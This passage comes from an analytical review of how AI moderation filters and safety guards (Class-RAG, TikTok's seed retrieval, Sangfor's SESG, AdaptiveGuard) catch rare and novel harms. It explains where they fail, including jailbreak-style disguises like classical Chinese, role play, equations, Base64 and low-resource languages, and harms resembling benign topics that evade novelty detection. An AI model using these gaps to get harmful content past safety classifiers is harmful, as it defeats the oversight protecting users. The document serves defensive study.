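The search also returns four examples when the library holds nothing relevant. In one case from Chen and colleagues, the input is a caption about a clock tower, with stray spaces in the words. The search returned two prompts labeled unsafe, about old men, and two labeled safe, about a dancer and a laughing child. The explanation attached to one of the unsafe prompts appears to be an error message. The judge gets no similarity scores, so it must infer from the text alone that these examples are irrelevant. Xiaohongshu's filter avoids this by ignoring cases whose match is too weak.

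### What clustering keeps and what it drops

The judge's training data and first library come from CoPro, a dataset introduced in *Latent Guard* (Liu, Khakzar and colleagues, 2024) and built around 723 harmful concepts. A language model wrote unsafe prompts about each concept, then rewrote them to remove the harm, so that "a man gets murdered" might become "a man gets kissed". The training set covers 578 of the concepts, and the other 145 appear only in the test set.

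To build the library, Chen and colleagues sorted each concept's safe prompts into seven clusters and kept a central prompt from each. They did the same with the unsafe prompts. The library contained 3,484 safe and 3,566 unsafe entries. A concept with 500 prompts would get no more entries than one with 50, which protects well against popularity bias. However, the method requires a concept label on every prompt, and real traffic isn't labeled.

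The second, "external" library had no such labels. Its prompts come from two other datasets, UD and I2P++. I2P++ combines I2P, a set of unsafe prompts, with ordinary photo captions that Chen and colleagues assume are safe. They used 30% of each dataset for the library and the rest for testing. This time they asked for 1,000 clusters of safe prompts and 1,000 of unsafe ones, then discarded every cluster with fewer than two prompts. That left 991 safe entries but only 700 unsafe ones.

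The loss was lopsided mostly because the unsafe clusters had fewer prompts. I2P contains 4,703 prompts, so about 1,400 were available for the library. Even if all 426 available UD prompts were also unsafe, the 1,000 unsafe clusters averaged fewer than two prompts each, compared with more than seven for the safe clusters. Many unsafe prompts were therefore bound to end up alone in a cluster. If each of the 300 discarded clusters held one prompt, the rule removed at least 16% of the unsafe prompts.

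Clustering reduces the dominance of the most common harms but can remove the rarest ones altogether. If a harm has only one example, and that example is unlike everything else, it forms its own cluster and the rule discards it. If the example is close to some more common prompts, it joins their cluster, and one of those prompts will probably represent the cluster. A harm with two examples can disappear in the same ways, since they may land in different clusters. A harm with 100 examples fills several clusters and loses little.

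One could sensibly drop isolated prompts because some will be mislabelled and others will be common harms in odd wording. But Chen and colleagues don't give a reason for the rule or test a library with the 300 clusters put back, so it is unknown how many harms Class-RAG misses because of the rule.

Two other results suggest that this loss could matter. Chen and colleagues also made smaller versions of the external library by reclustering it into fewer groups. Halving it lowered AUPRC on I2P++ from 0.791 to 0.685, so the entries that clustering had merged were not interchangeable. In the library experiments by Lu and colleagues, each case in the best collection of 40,000 was alone in its cluster. Meta's rule would have removed every case, although those clusters grouped only near-duplicates and so were tighter than Meta's.

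Xiaohongshu instead guards against bad labels by having moderators review a sample from each batch of new cases. The batch is admitted only if at least 95% of the sampled labels agree with the moderators' own. A one-off case can get into the library this way, but it may still have little effect. Lu and colleagues set each case's similarity threshold by testing it on other posts, weighing the violations it catches against the false alarms it causes. If no harmful post in the test resembles the case, a low threshold adds false alarms without catching more violations, so the procedure will tend to choose a high one.

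### When the library does not cover a prompt

The main evidence that coverage matters comes from I2P++. A filter that guessed at random would have an AUPRC of about 0.16 on this test, because about 16% of the prompts are unsafe. The last column of the table averages results on the original prompts and eight altered versions, with changes such as typos or stray punctuation.

| Filter | Original prompts | Nine versions |
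|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 fine-tuned without retrieval | 0.165 | 0.14 |
| Class-RAG given no examples | 0.377 | 0.303 |
| Class-RAG with the CoPro library | 0.229 | 0.235 |
| The same plus 212 external entries | 0.548 | 0.501 |
| plus 425 | 0.634 | 0.554 |
| plus 850 | 0.685 | 0.577 |
| plus all 1,691 | 0.791 | 0.677 |

The first 212 entries account for more than half of the improvement, and the last doubling still helped considerably. Retrieving more examples per prompt also helped. With the full library, the average over the nine versions was 0.632 with two examples, 0.677 with the usual four and 0.721 with eight.

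The second and third rows are more worrying, and Chen and colleagues do not comment on them. On these unfamiliar prompts, the judge did better with no examples than with examples from a library that didn't cover them. The same happened on UD, where AUPRC was 0.959 without examples and 0.917 with the CoPro library. Irrelevant examples apparently mislead the judge. If the library contains nothing similar to a rare harm, retrieval could therefore fail to help and may even make the harm harder to recognise. Showing the judge only examples above some minimum similarity might fix this, but Chen and colleagues did not try it.

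It is less clear how much of this applies to rare harms. I2P covers the same seven broad categories as CoPro, including violence, self-harm and hate, so the first library already covered these subjects, and the new prompts differed mainly in source and style. All the unsafe prompts in I2P++ also come from one collection and all the safe ones from another, so the judge may have learned from the external examples to tell the two collections apart. Wang and colleagues found the same mistake in classifiers trained on mismatched data.

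CoPro's 145 held-out concepts come closer to a test of novel harms, because neither the judge's training data nor the first library included them. Class-RAG and the Llama model without retrieval both had an AUPRC of 1.000 on these concepts. On the altered prompts, averaged over the nine versions, Class-RAG led by 0.938 to 0.908 on concepts in its library, but only by 0.920 to 0.915 on new ones. So retrieval contributed very little where the library had no examples of the concept.

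The perfect scores are also somewhat suspect. CoPro labels a prompt about a surgeon's steady hand guiding a scalpel "unsafe" because it might encourage self-harm, but labels an almost identical prompt about a surgeon's "confident hand" safe. A model couldn't reproduce such labels without error from a general understanding of harm alone, so both models had probably learned something about how CoPro's prompts were written. That won't help them detect real novel harms.

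### Swapping the labels

Chen and colleagues also tested how closely the judge follows its examples. They swapped every label in the CoPro library, removed the explanations and repeated the test on familiar concepts. The judge changed its verdict from safe to unsafe for 99.49% of the prompts that were really safe, but from unsafe to safe for only 12.29% of those that were really unsafe.

The judge kept almost 88% of its unsafe verdicts even though the most similar prompts it was shown were labelled "safe". A vote among those neighbours would have let most of the unsafe prompts through, so the result is encouraging for catching a rare harm that sits among harmless entries. However, moderators who add safe examples to stop false alarms may find that these don't change the judge's verdicts, a weakness that Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

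A later test seems to show the same pattern. Lu and colleagues ran a version of Class-RAG on Xiaohongshu posts before and after the policy change mentioned earlier, which exempted some content once considered risky. The share of safe posts it classified as safe fell from 85.3% to 69.3%, while the share for their voting system barely changed, from 88.3% to 88.0%. They describe Class-RAG's library as editable but do not say whether they relabelled it for this test, and they were comparing it with their own competing design.

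Chen and colleagues attribute the judge's resistance to Llama 3's safety training and to unsafe content the model has memorised. But they had also fine-tuned it on prompts about these same concepts, so the experiment can't separate general knowledge of harm from memory of CoPro. Only the general knowledge would help with a harm outside the training data. Chen and colleagues also don't break down the changed verdicts by concept, so the 12.29% figure could mean a small weakness on every concept or, if the prompts are spread evenly, complete failure on about 70 of the 578.

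Fine-tuning may also explain why the judge follows its examples so closely in the other direction. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) gave small language models examples with inverted labels, and on two sets of film reviews only about half of the predictions matched the inverted labels. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) found that models trained to work with examples handled reversed labels much better than models that were only prompted. If an operator adds a single example of a new harm, it may therefore have little effect unless the judge is fine-tuned.

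### What judges know without examples

More recent guards give a better idea of what a judge can contribute by itself. *BELLS-O* (2026) tested such systems on harmful chatbot responses in 11 categories, with 100 examples in each. Depending on the category, Meta's Llama Guard 4 caught between 42.2% and 87.2% of them, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b caught between 74.6% and 99.4%.

The model performed best on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Few users ask about these, but their severity may compensate for their rarity, as it may for the practices that the EU's AI Act prohibits. A judge could have extensive information about nerve agents but none about a drug that appeared last month.

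Gaps also differ from model to model. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) reports that OpenAI's moderation service blocked 46% of harmful medical queries, apparently because its training data lacked well-disguised ones. A small version of Llama Guard 3 blocked over 98%, but it also blocked 6.4% of harmless clinical queries. Using two different judges might therefore catch some rare harms that one alone would miss, but their false alarms would also add up.

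### Where past decisions are scarce

Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, offer the best available comparison between large and small libraries of stored examples for a judge. They tested two models, Jev and Laya, which read instructions in ordinary language but return a choice or a probability instead of text. In one task, the model had to name the community rule that a Reddit comment broke, or answer that it broke none. In some set-ups, it also saw the five most similar past decisions from the same community.

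The table gives the share of violations for which Jev named the right rule.

| What Jev received | Six largest communities | Full test set |
|---|---|---|
| All the community's rules | 37.1% | 35.3% |
| All the rules and five past decisions | 62.3% | 43.9% |
| Five past decisions and only the rules they involved | 66.0% | 28.7% |

Without past decisions, comments from the largest communities were about as hard as those in the full test set, which also includes small communities. Adding the decisions raised the result by 25 points in the largest communities and by less than 9 on the full test set. Popularity bias would produce this pattern, since large communities have more stored material. But Jev could also search every other discussion in the data for the large communities, and only the official training portion for the full test set. The comparison therefore shows that the number of close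 precedents available affected the result, but not how much of that effect came from community size.

The last row shows a danger in letting retrieval limit the possible verdicts. Jev can't choose a rule unless at least one of the five past decisions involves it. This did no harm in the largest communities, but on the full test set Jev missed about a third of the violations it would otherwise have identified. Overall accuracy still rose from 53.6% to 58.2%, because Jev was more likely to correctly classify a harmless comment as breaking no rule.

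Retrieved examples do not help every judge. On OLID, a collection of tweets, the five nearest examples raised Jev's AUC for offensive language from 0.789 to 0.816 and lowered Laya's from 0.800 to 0.702. Laya had a slightly higher AUC than Jev without examples, so we can't tell from a judge's performance without examples whether it will use them well.

With a suitable judge, a few examples can be enough to introduce a new category. *Customize Multi-modal RAI Guardrails with Precedent-based predictions* (2025) describes an image filter that was trained on ten categories with 160 images each and then had to enforce an eleventh with only 16 images. Ordinary trained guards tended to miss violations of the new policy, and retrieving precedents improved F1 by 16.7%. Meta's clustering rule would still have yielded far fewer than 16 examples for a one-off harm.

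*CHAIRO* (2026) also draws a general rule from several similar cases and gives the judge both the rule and the cases. It outperformed ordinary fine-tuning and retrieval, and people preferred its rules to rules drawn from a single case 85% of the time. A written rule can cover variants that no stored example resembles. But the 85% preference suggests that a harm with only one stored case would get a weaker rule.

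### RAG-Safe and Google's advertisements

Salinas-Medina and Liu (2026), in *RAG-Safe*, tried to reduce missed harms in systems of this type. On their small test set, conventional retrieval with a language-model judge caught only 44% of harmful content, whether they used commercial services or open models. They raised recall to about 56% by adding paraphrased examples close to the boundary between harmful and harmless, retrieving a more varied set of examples, and choosing thresholds that favour recall. Overall accuracy stayed at about 66%.

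If accuracy did not change at all, every extra harm caught came with one extra false alarm. That may be a good tradeoff for a safety filter, but lowering the threshold alone can produce it. A classifier without retrieval behaved much the same way, and Salinas-Medina and Liu conclude that the gains don't depend on the architecture. Retrieving varied examples should in principle help catch rare harms, because near-copies of a common example can no longer fill all the retrieved results. Salinas-Medina and Liu don't report the separate effect of varied retrieval or how recall differs between rare and common harms, so this remains a guess.

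Google uses retrieval for a problem closer to Meta's original one. In *Google Ads Content Moderation with RAG*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025) describe a language model that checks advertisements using retrieved examples and added reasoning. They say it can enforce rules against a new pattern of violation within days, and that it memorises and generalises better than earlier models. Their summary gives no figures, so it is unclear how many examples a new pattern needs.

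An earlier Google system also used clustering, but with nearly the opposite effect on one-off cases. Because checking every advertisement with a language model would cost too much, the system described in *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation* (Fuxman, Chia and colleagues, 2024) grouped similar advertisements, had the model review one from each group and applied its verdict to the others. An advertisement unlike any other would form its own group and get its own review. But a rare violation that resembles many harmless advertisements would be more likely to be missed, because it would be grouped with them and given the same verdict. This applies only to advertisements that an initial filter has selected as candidates for review.

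## TikTok: finding new harmful videos from a few examples

TikTok users copy popular videos, so a new kind of harmful video can multiply within days. *Embedding-based Retrieval in Multimodal Content Moderation* (Liang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that updating a classifier to recognise it takes five days on average. The paper describes another method, which TikTok runs alongside its classifiers and which can deal with a new trend within one day. Moderators or software pick a few example videos, called seeds, and the system searches new uploads for similar ones. The test results are the strongest evidence that similarity search can help with new harms, but every harm in the tests had already become a trend.

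### From seeds to a verdict

The embedding model learned from 430 million videos, 230 million of which had detailed risk labels. Its training method, supervised contrastive learning, pulls videos with the same label together and pushes other videos apart. Each training batch contains two altered copies of every video. For a copy *i* with embedding *z<sub>i</sub>*, let *P*(*i*) be the other copies in the batch with the same label. Training minimises

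$$L = \sum_i \frac{-1}{|P(i)|} \sum_{p \in P(i)} \ln \frac{\exp(z_i \cdot z_p/\tau)}{\sum_{a \neq i} \exp(z_i \cdot z_a/\tau)}$$

where τ is a constant that controls how much the closest videos count. The loss is small if each copy is much closer to those with its own label than to the rest of the batch.

Popularity can affect these embeddings because the loss has a term for every copy, which gives common labels the most influence. A video with a rare label may also have only its own altered copy as a match in its batch, and the model can't learn from that pair what videos of that kind have in common.

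The labels seem to matter less than one might expect, though. Liang and colleagues tested several models on four moderation tasks and measured the share of the top 200 results that were relevant. Their own model scored between 69% and 89%. MoCo, which uses no labels, scored 4 to 12 percentage points lower when trained on the same videos.

Once a trend has seeds, the system gives each new video a risk score equal to its highest cosine similarity to any seed. Different thresholds trigger different actions, such as restricting a video or sending it to a moderator. The system also tracks how many of its top matches are correct and adjusts the seeds and thresholds, though this feedback covers only the videos it retrieves.

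### Twenty-five trends offline, three online

Liang and colleagues first tested the system on stored videos from 25 trends, mixed with randomly chosen harmless ones. Neither the retrieval system nor the classifier was trained on these videos. The retrieval system used 5% of each trend's videos as seeds.

| | AUPRC | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 0.350 | 0.853 | 40.5 |
| Retrieval, images only | 0.892 | 0.962 | 86.9 |
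| Retrieval, images and text | 0.955 | 0.996 | 94.5 |

They then examined three trends on the live platform.

| | Videos | Caught by retrieval | Caught by the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend 1 | 141 | 138 (97.9%) | 3 (2.1%) |
| Trend 2 | 120 | 115 (95.8%) | 2 (1.7%) |
| Trend 3 | 225 | 225 (100%) | 2 (0.9%) |

A few seeds can be enough because the embedding model has already learned to tell videos apart. The seeds only have to mark the region where the new trend lies, whereas a classifier usually needs many labelled examples to learn a new boundary. The method suits trends especially well because their videos imitate one another and so tend to have similar embeddings. Examples of a harm without a common template may be scattered across the embedding space, as Kim and colleagues found with requests for disinformation.

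Part of retrieval's advantage over the classifier comes from the examples themselves, since retrieval had examples of every trend and the classifier had none. A small classifier trained on the seeds' embeddings might have done well too, but Liang and colleagues did not try one.

A later TikTok paper suggests that a few examples would not have been enough to make a large classifier work well. In *When Rules Fall Short*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned video language models to recognise new forms of clickbait, varying the number of examples of these forms from 8 to 512. Accuracy improved with more examples, but even with 512 it stayed far below that of a language-model agent without this fine-tuning.

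The classifier in Liang and colleagues' test still had an AUC of 0.853 on new trends, far above the 0.5 that guessing would give. Its very low recall on the live platform may be partly due to a high threshold, as with the disguised prompts that Reflex-Guard missed.

The reported recall of over 95% for retrieval is probably too high. Nobody can check every upload on TikTok, and Liang and colleagues don't explain how they counted the videos in each trend. If they found most of them with the retrieval system itself, their count would leave out many of the videos it missed. Retrieval's very large lead over the classifier is more reliable, because the classifier missed nearly all the videos that retrieval found.

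False alarms are harder to judge because the offline test had at most 50 harmless videos for each harmful one, and random videos seldom resemble a particular trend. On the live platform, users published more than 42.2 billion videos in the second quarter of 2026, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026), which is about 460 million a day. A system that wrongly flagged one harmless video in 10,000 would flag about 46,000 a day, far more than the 486 videos in the three trends combined. Liang and colleagues give no precision for those trends, but they report that retrieval increased the total number of moderation actions by 10.32% without significantly changing other key metrics, which they don't name.

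### Small trends and large ones

The offline trends ranged from 200 to 20,000 videos, so the smallest had 10 seeds and the largest had 1,000. The test did not include any harms with only one or two known examples.

Results across this range could still have shown whether recall falls as trends get smaller, but Liang and colleagues give only one score for all 25 trends. If they pooled the videos before calculating it, a trend with 20,000 videos counted as much as a hundred trends with 200 each, and poor results on the small trends would hardly affect the score.

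Retrieval probably catches a smaller share of the videos in trends with fewer seeds, because each seed is another chance of a match. If each seed independently had a 5% chance of matching a new video in its trend, ten seeds would catch 40% of the videos and 1,000 would catch practically all of them. The three live trends are mild evidence against a gap that large, since retrieval did very well on trends with only 120 to 225 videos, but Liang and colleagues don't give the number of seeds for those trends.

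Choosing seeds at random also made the offline test easier, because random seeds come from every stage of a trend, including later variations. A moderator who acts on the first day has only the earliest versions.

### How a harm gets its first seed

Two of TikTok's three ways of choosing seeds favour common harms. One uses DBSCAN, an algorithm that forms a cluster of embeddings only where enough videos lie within a set distance of one another, and treats isolated videos as noise. A harm with too few videos can't form a cluster of its own, so it gets no seed from this method. Meta's rule of discarding clusters with a single prompt had a similar effect.

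Another method keeps seeds that have performed well. If a seed retrieved *n* videos over a recent period and *r* of them were harmful, its precision is

$$p = \frac{r}{n}$$

The system keeps the seed if *p* is above a threshold. In a hypothetical week, two seeds each retrieve ten harmless videos. The seed for a common harm also retrieves 190 harmful videos, so its precision is 190/200, or 95%. The seed for a rare harm also retrieves the only two videos of that harm that exist, so its precision is 2/12, or 17%. With a threshold of 80%, the system would drop the rare harm's seed even though that seed retrieved every video of the harm.

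This rule spares moderators the heavy workload that a seed with 17% precision creates. But a severe harm may justify that work, so using a single precision threshold for all harms is a poor choice.

Moderators can also supply seeds from user reports and their own knowledge. This is the best route for a rare harm, since one reported video could be enough. TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026) mentions other possible sources. Hundreds of specialist organisations have their own channel for reporting harmful content, and TikTok's staff investigate new kinds of harm. The company's automated systems may also send videos with many views to moderators. That limits how many people see a harmful video, but it does little to uncover harms with small audiences.

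TikTok's public figures can't show how often a harmful video gets past all these routes. allAfrica reports that in the second quarter of 2026, TikTok removed 99.5% of violating videos before any user reported them. But that percentage covers only videos that TikTok eventually removed, so it leaves out any harmful video that no system flagged and no user reported.

### Matching a known harm or noticing a new one

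TikTok's tests strongly support the claim that similarity search can find more examples of a harm that someone has already noticed. They provide no evidence that it can detect a harm nobody has noticed, because the search was given seed videos for every trend.

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* also supports the first claim, using posts from Bluesky. Researchers took 1,000 posts that Bluesky had moderated and found the 1,000 most similar posts that it had not. They judged 34.6% of these unsafe, about 13 times the 2.7% rate among randomly chosen posts.

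Bluesky's own moderation caught only 12% of the unsafe posts in the random sample. That estimate is rough, since the sample contained fewer than 30 unsafe posts. The experiment also doesn't show how many of the missed posts were close enough to a known case for a similarity search to find them.

A harm can be rare in traffic and still be well covered in the library. Roblox (2025), a gaming platform, describes Sentinel, a system that looks for signs of child grooming among about six billion chat messages a day. Sentinel compares messages with 13,000 harmful examples from conversations in which moderators had confirmed a violation, and with a separate library of harmless chat. It then measures the skewness of each user's scores instead of their average, so that many friendly messages don't hide a few suspicious ones. Sentinel accounted for 35% of the cases Roblox detected in the first half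 of 2025. The share of all grooming that it catches is unknown.

TikTok also uses similarity search for livestreams. *Dynamic Content Moderation in Livestreams* (Yew, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that runs a classifier alongside a search of past violations. The search adds about 22% to the classifier's coverage. It compares streams only with known violations, though the paper presents it as a way to detect novel ones. Its categories include copyright infringement and duplicate content, where a new violation may be another copy of an old one.

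The livestream classifier performs much better than the one in Liang and colleagues' test, with 67% recall at 80% precision. The search had 66% recall on a separate test, although the paper's abstract gives 76%. The classifier was trained on two million labelled clips, so retrieval's enormous lead on new trends probably depends on the classifier having no examples of them.

Similarity alone also caused many false alarms on livestreams, because unrelated streams often share backgrounds and screen layouts. TikTok reduced these by adding a model that compares both speech and images. *Now You See the Hate* (2026) found a related problem with hateful symbols hidden inside pictures. Its system can search for a newly added symbol without retraining its final classifier, but a version trained only to match symbols failed as a moderation tool. In both systems, someone has to add the new example first.

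### TikTok's search for new problems

Yu and colleagues describe how TikTok notices new problems. In the manual process, user reports and moderator checks produce a set of suspicious videos. A team then decides whether these have enough impact and potential for harm to justify a new rule. Judging impact makes sense when staff are limited, but it makes small harms less likely to lead to a new rule. In past cases, the process took an average of 25.8 days from finding a suspicious video to changing the rules.

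TikTok has since automated part of this work with a language-model agent, which cut the average to 7.7 days, including human review. The agent first decides whether a video violates the general purpose of a category such as clickbait, then sets aside videos that existing rules cover. It can compare the embeddings of the remaining videos with those of the written rules. If a video's highest similarity to any rule is below 0.4, it goes into a pool of possible new problems. A clustering algorithm then divides the pool into groups. The seed system, by contrast, lets videos with low similarity pass.

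The agent found, for example, a form of clickbait disguised as a game. When TikTok trained a classifier with the agent's updated clickbait rules, the share of views going to videos with new problems fell by 14.9%. For clickbait, embeddings alone helped the agent only slightly on a test that required it to distinguish harmless videos, known problems, variants and new problems. Its average F1 across the four classes was 36.8 without any tools, 37.4 with embeddings, and 62.9 with both embeddings and TikTok's existing classifiers.

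This search can still miss rare harms. Each agent looks for problems within one existing category, so a harm outside all of them may look normal to every agent. The clustering step also produced a fixed number of groups, four in the tests, and could group a one-off problem with something else.

The agent can also miss small trends because it processes only about 30,000 videos a day, or roughly one in 15,000 at the 2026 upload rate. If TikTok chose them at random, the agent would have about a 73% chance of seeing at least one video from a 20,000-video trend, but only a 1.5% chance for a trend of 225. Yu and colleagues don't explain how TikTok chooses the videos, and a selection based on user reports could improve those chances.

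*LLM-Enhanced Topical Trend Detection at Snapchat* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that ignores topics with fewer than a set number of posters, to "reduce long-tail noise". For each remaining topic, it divides the current number of posters by an average of recent peaks and combines the results over several time windows into a score, which has to reach 1.8. Reviewers judged 92.8% of the detected trends to be real, but Zhao and colleagues could not measure how many the system missed because no complete list of trends exists. Snapchat uses the detector for search and recommendations, where ignoring small topics does little damage. A safety team that relied on the same method would overlook small harms, as well as larger ones that continue at a steady rate.

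## Sangfor and Clio: looking for new harms in live traffic

TikTok's agent looks for new problems among videos that resemble none of its written rules. The security company Sangfor similarly searches chatbot traffic for conversations unlike anything in its filter's training data. Clio, a system from Claude's developer Anthropic, groups conversations by subject so that staff can notice misuse nobody predicted. Neither search needs a stored example of a harm, so both can find new harms, provided they occur often enough to form a group.

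### New disguises and new subjects

Since April 2026, Sangfor has updated its chatbot filter mainly through a system called SESG (Self-Evolving Safety Guardrails). The filter is a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, and its first version was trained on about 200,000 labelled conversations. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* divides the threats that get past the filter into two types. The first is a new disguise, which puts a familiar harmful request in an unfamiliar form, such as classical Chinese or a system of equations. The second is a new subject, such as betting strategies, which users ask about in plain wording but which the filter's training data did not cover.

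Sangfor's security staff collect new disguises for SESG manually from customer feedback, their own test attacks, research papers and online forums. They put together at least 30 examples of each disguise.

New subjects can also come from customers, but here SESG adds an automatic search. It embeds each conversation with a general-purpose model called BGE-M3 and finds the ten most similar examples in the filter's training data. The conversation's novelty score is its average cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) from those ten:

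$$s(x) = \frac{1}{10} \sum_{x' \in N_{10}(x)} \left(1 - \cos(\phi(x), \phi(x'))\right)$$

Here φ(*x*) is the embedding of conversation *x*, and *N*<sub>10</sub>(*x*) is the set of its ten nearest training examples, harmful and harmless alike.

Suppose the cut-off is 0.3. A question about an unfamiliar drug, whose ten nearest examples have an average similarity of 0.55, scores 0.45 and counts as novel. Averaging over ten examples also helps detect subjects that are present but rare in the training data. If three examples on the same subject have a similarity of 0.9 and the other seven neighbours have 0.6, the score is 0.31, just above the cut-off. A score based only on the nearest example would be 0.1, and the conversation would not count as novel.

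SESG sets the cut-off by scoring every training example against the others and taking the 99th percentile, the score that only 1% of them exceed. It then clusters the conversations that score above the cut-off and sends each cluster with at least 30 conversations to the security team. The team decides whether the cluster is a new harm, a harmless change in what people talk about, or noise.

### From 30 examples to an updated filter

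Once staff confirm a threat, language models write about 4,000 new training examples, half of them harmful. If the threat involves a new subject, the harmless examples cover that subject too. The gambling set, for instance, includes content that discourages betting. Without such examples, the filter could get the right answers by blocking every mention of gambling.

SESG then runs the current filter eight times on each example. It keeps every example that the filter gets wrong at least once or classifies with an average confidence of 80% or less, along with some of the easier ones. The amount of training data for a harm therefore depends on how badly the filter handles it, not on how common it is in traffic. This is a sensible protection against popularity bias and requires only about 30 real cases.

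Each new version trains on all the data kept so far. Sangfor releases the version if its F1 on the new threat is at least 95 and its F1 on every earlier threat has fallen by no more than 5 points. A version that falls short gets either a further stage of training or a new batch of examples, and staff take over after two failures. A successful update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the old manual process.

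From April to June 2026, SESG dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The table gives F1 scores for the six the paper examines in detail.

| Threat | Harmful test cases | First version | After its own update | Best of eight outside filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese (disguise) | 1,039 | 72.68 | 96.65 | 93.39 |
| False territorial claims (subject) | 2,034 | 21.56 | 98.98 | 27.05 |
| Dangerous safety advice (subject) | 128 | 60.96 | 99.21 | 88.79 |
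| Help with gambling (subject) | 357 | 52.42 | 98.61 | 84.24 |
| Role play (disguise) | 1,260 | 84.13 | 98.44 | 86.59 |
| Mathematical notation (disguise) | 413 | 57.95 | 97.00 | 78.35 |

The first version of the filter caught only 42.58% of the harmful gambling requests. The updated version caught 98.88% and wrongly blocked 1.50% of the harmless ones. With role play, the first version caught 97.38% of the harmful cases but also blocked 66.87% of the harmless ones, so unfamiliar input can cause false alarms as well as misses.

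SESG could not deal with one threat, an attack in a low-resource language, meaning one with little text available for training models. The language models that write SESG's examples were weak in that language, so they produced poor training data. Writing more examples can help when a harm is rare in traffic or in the filter's training data, but it works less well when the language is rare in the training text of the models writing them.

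### Was rarity the cause?

The filter missed the three new subjects largely because its training data lacked them. Sangfor trained a larger model, with eight billion parameters, on the same original data, and it did no better. It scored 20.32 on territorial claims, 58.57 on dangerous advice and 47.51 on gambling. After the full series of updates, both models scored above 98 on all three.

Adding examples of one new subject also did little to improve the filter's performance on another. After the update for false territorial claims, the score on dangerous safety advice, another kind of misinformation, barely changed, from 71.29 to 70.00. This is less encouraging than the earlier experiment, in which a classifier handled three of four withheld topics well. But Sangfor chose these subjects because its filter had missed them, so they are probably harder than a typical unseen subject.

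The choice of test cases may exaggerate the early failures. According to *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, the test cases were harmful conversations that the filter had let through and harmless ones that it had blocked, plus some harmless cases written by staff. Testing a filter on its own mistakes makes it look worse than it is on the subject as a whole. The paper's description can't apply exactly to the first version, which caught nearly all the harmful role play, but the test probably still exaggerates the failures somewhat.

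Comparisons with outside filters are even harder to interpret, especially for territorial claims. One of the harmful examples is a question about whether hot pot in Chongqing has switched to Korean chilli paste, based on the false premise that the city belongs to South Korea. Sangfor's ten harm categories follow the legal requirements where its filter operates, and violations of territorial sovereignty are classed as a danger to national security. Most other companies would have no reason to block this question. Meta's LlamaGuard 3 scored 0.88 on the territorial claims, which may only mean that it follows different rules. Its score of 66.67 on dangerous safety advice is better evidence of its abilities, since that advice is harmful by almost any standard.

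Sangfor's first version missed claims about territorial sovereignty even though the topic was already on its list. The claims were absent from its training data rather than rare in traffic. Customers' conversations supplied more than 2,000 harmful test cases within about three months.

Dangerous safety advice is the only one of the six threats that the paper describes as rare in live traffic. An example is telling people to turn on an extractor fan during a gas leak, which can ignite the gas. The updated filter's F1 of 99.21 corresponds to two mistakes in 184 test cases. The test is small, but it suggests that once someone has found a few dozen cases of a rare harm, SESG can help the filter detect it as well as it detects common harms.

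### Noticing an unfamiliar subject

Finding those first cases is harder. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes another filter that looks for unusual prompts and learns from them. It measures the Mahalanobis distance from a prompt's embedding to the average safe prompt and to the average unsafe one, and treats the prompt as new if both distances exceed a cut-off. As in SESG, the cut-off is the 99th percentile of the training data.

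In Yang and colleagues' tests, the detector caught 95.5% of prompts in ten disguises, including Base64 and Zulu. All of these prompts were unusual in form, and the filter had also trained on 17,176 other disguised prompts to separate them from ordinary language.

Sangfor tested AdaptiveGuard on its six threats. AdaptiveGuard flagged none of the territorial claims or dangerous safety advice as unusual, so it never adapted to them, and its F1 stayed at 18.80 and 70.05 respectively. It did flag some of the gambling requests, so it can sometimes detect a new subject in plain wording. On the four threats it detected, it flagged only 20% to 60% of the examples. Sangfor still gave it the whole batch to learn from, so its scores on those four threats are higher than it would have achieved alone.

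SESG's novelty score should in principle detect more. Suppose the safe training data consists of cookery questions at (−3, 0) and legal questions at (3, 0). A new subject at (0, 0) lies exactly on the average, so a detector that measures distance from the average won't flag it. But the nearest training examples are 3 units away, so a detector that measures distance to neighbours can.

But the novelty score measures how unfamiliar a conversation is, not how harmful. The question about Chongqing is mostly about food, and its nearest training examples could well be harmless food questions. If their average similarity to it is 0.85, the novelty score is only 0.15. This example gives some reason to doubt the argument in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* that new subjects lie far from the training data in meaning. A rare harm that closely resembles a common harmless subject is a problem for both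 SESG's search and a vote among neighbours.

*Trust The Typical* (2026) proposes flagging prompts that are far from a collection of safe ones, and this method has the same difficulty. One of the paper's theoretical results depends on the share of harmful prompts that fall outside typical usage, so it doesn't guarantee that the method will catch a harmful prompt that looks typical.

Sangfor's paper doesn't evaluate the novelty score separately, so its results don't show how well the score works. It doesn't report what share of new harms exceeded the cut-off, how many clusters went to the security team or how many of the 15 threats the score found. It does report that new subjects are discovered mainly through customers, such as a bank that noticed the filter was letting through requests for help with gambling.

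The success rate of 14 out of 15 therefore measures how SESG responds to threats after someone has confirmed them. The 15 would not include a harm that the customers did not notice and the novelty score did not flag.

After learning from each disguise in turn, AdaptiveGuard caught every test attack, but Yang and colleagues had updated it only with actual attacks and didn't test it on harmless prompts in the same disguises. A filter that had learned to block all Base64 text would have done just as well on the Base64 attacks. SESG avoids this weakness by training on harmful and harmless examples of every new form, and its tests include both.

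### The cost of waiting for 30 cases

The minimum cluster size delays the discovery of rare harms even if the novelty score works perfectly. Suppose *N* conversations arrive each day, a share *f* of them involve a particular harm, and a share *q* of those exceed the cut-off and join the same cluster. The average time until the cluster has *m* members is

$$T = \frac{m}{N f q}$$

The table shows the wait for 30 members at a million conversations a day.

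| Harmful conversations per million | Wait if all join the cluster | Wait if half join |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 hours | 14 hours |
| 10 | 3 days | 6 days |
| 1 | 30 days | 60 days |
| 0.1 | 300 days | 600 days |

A harm that occurs once per million conversations therefore takes at least a month to reach the security team. The update that follows takes at most a day, so faster retraining would hardly shorten the total time.

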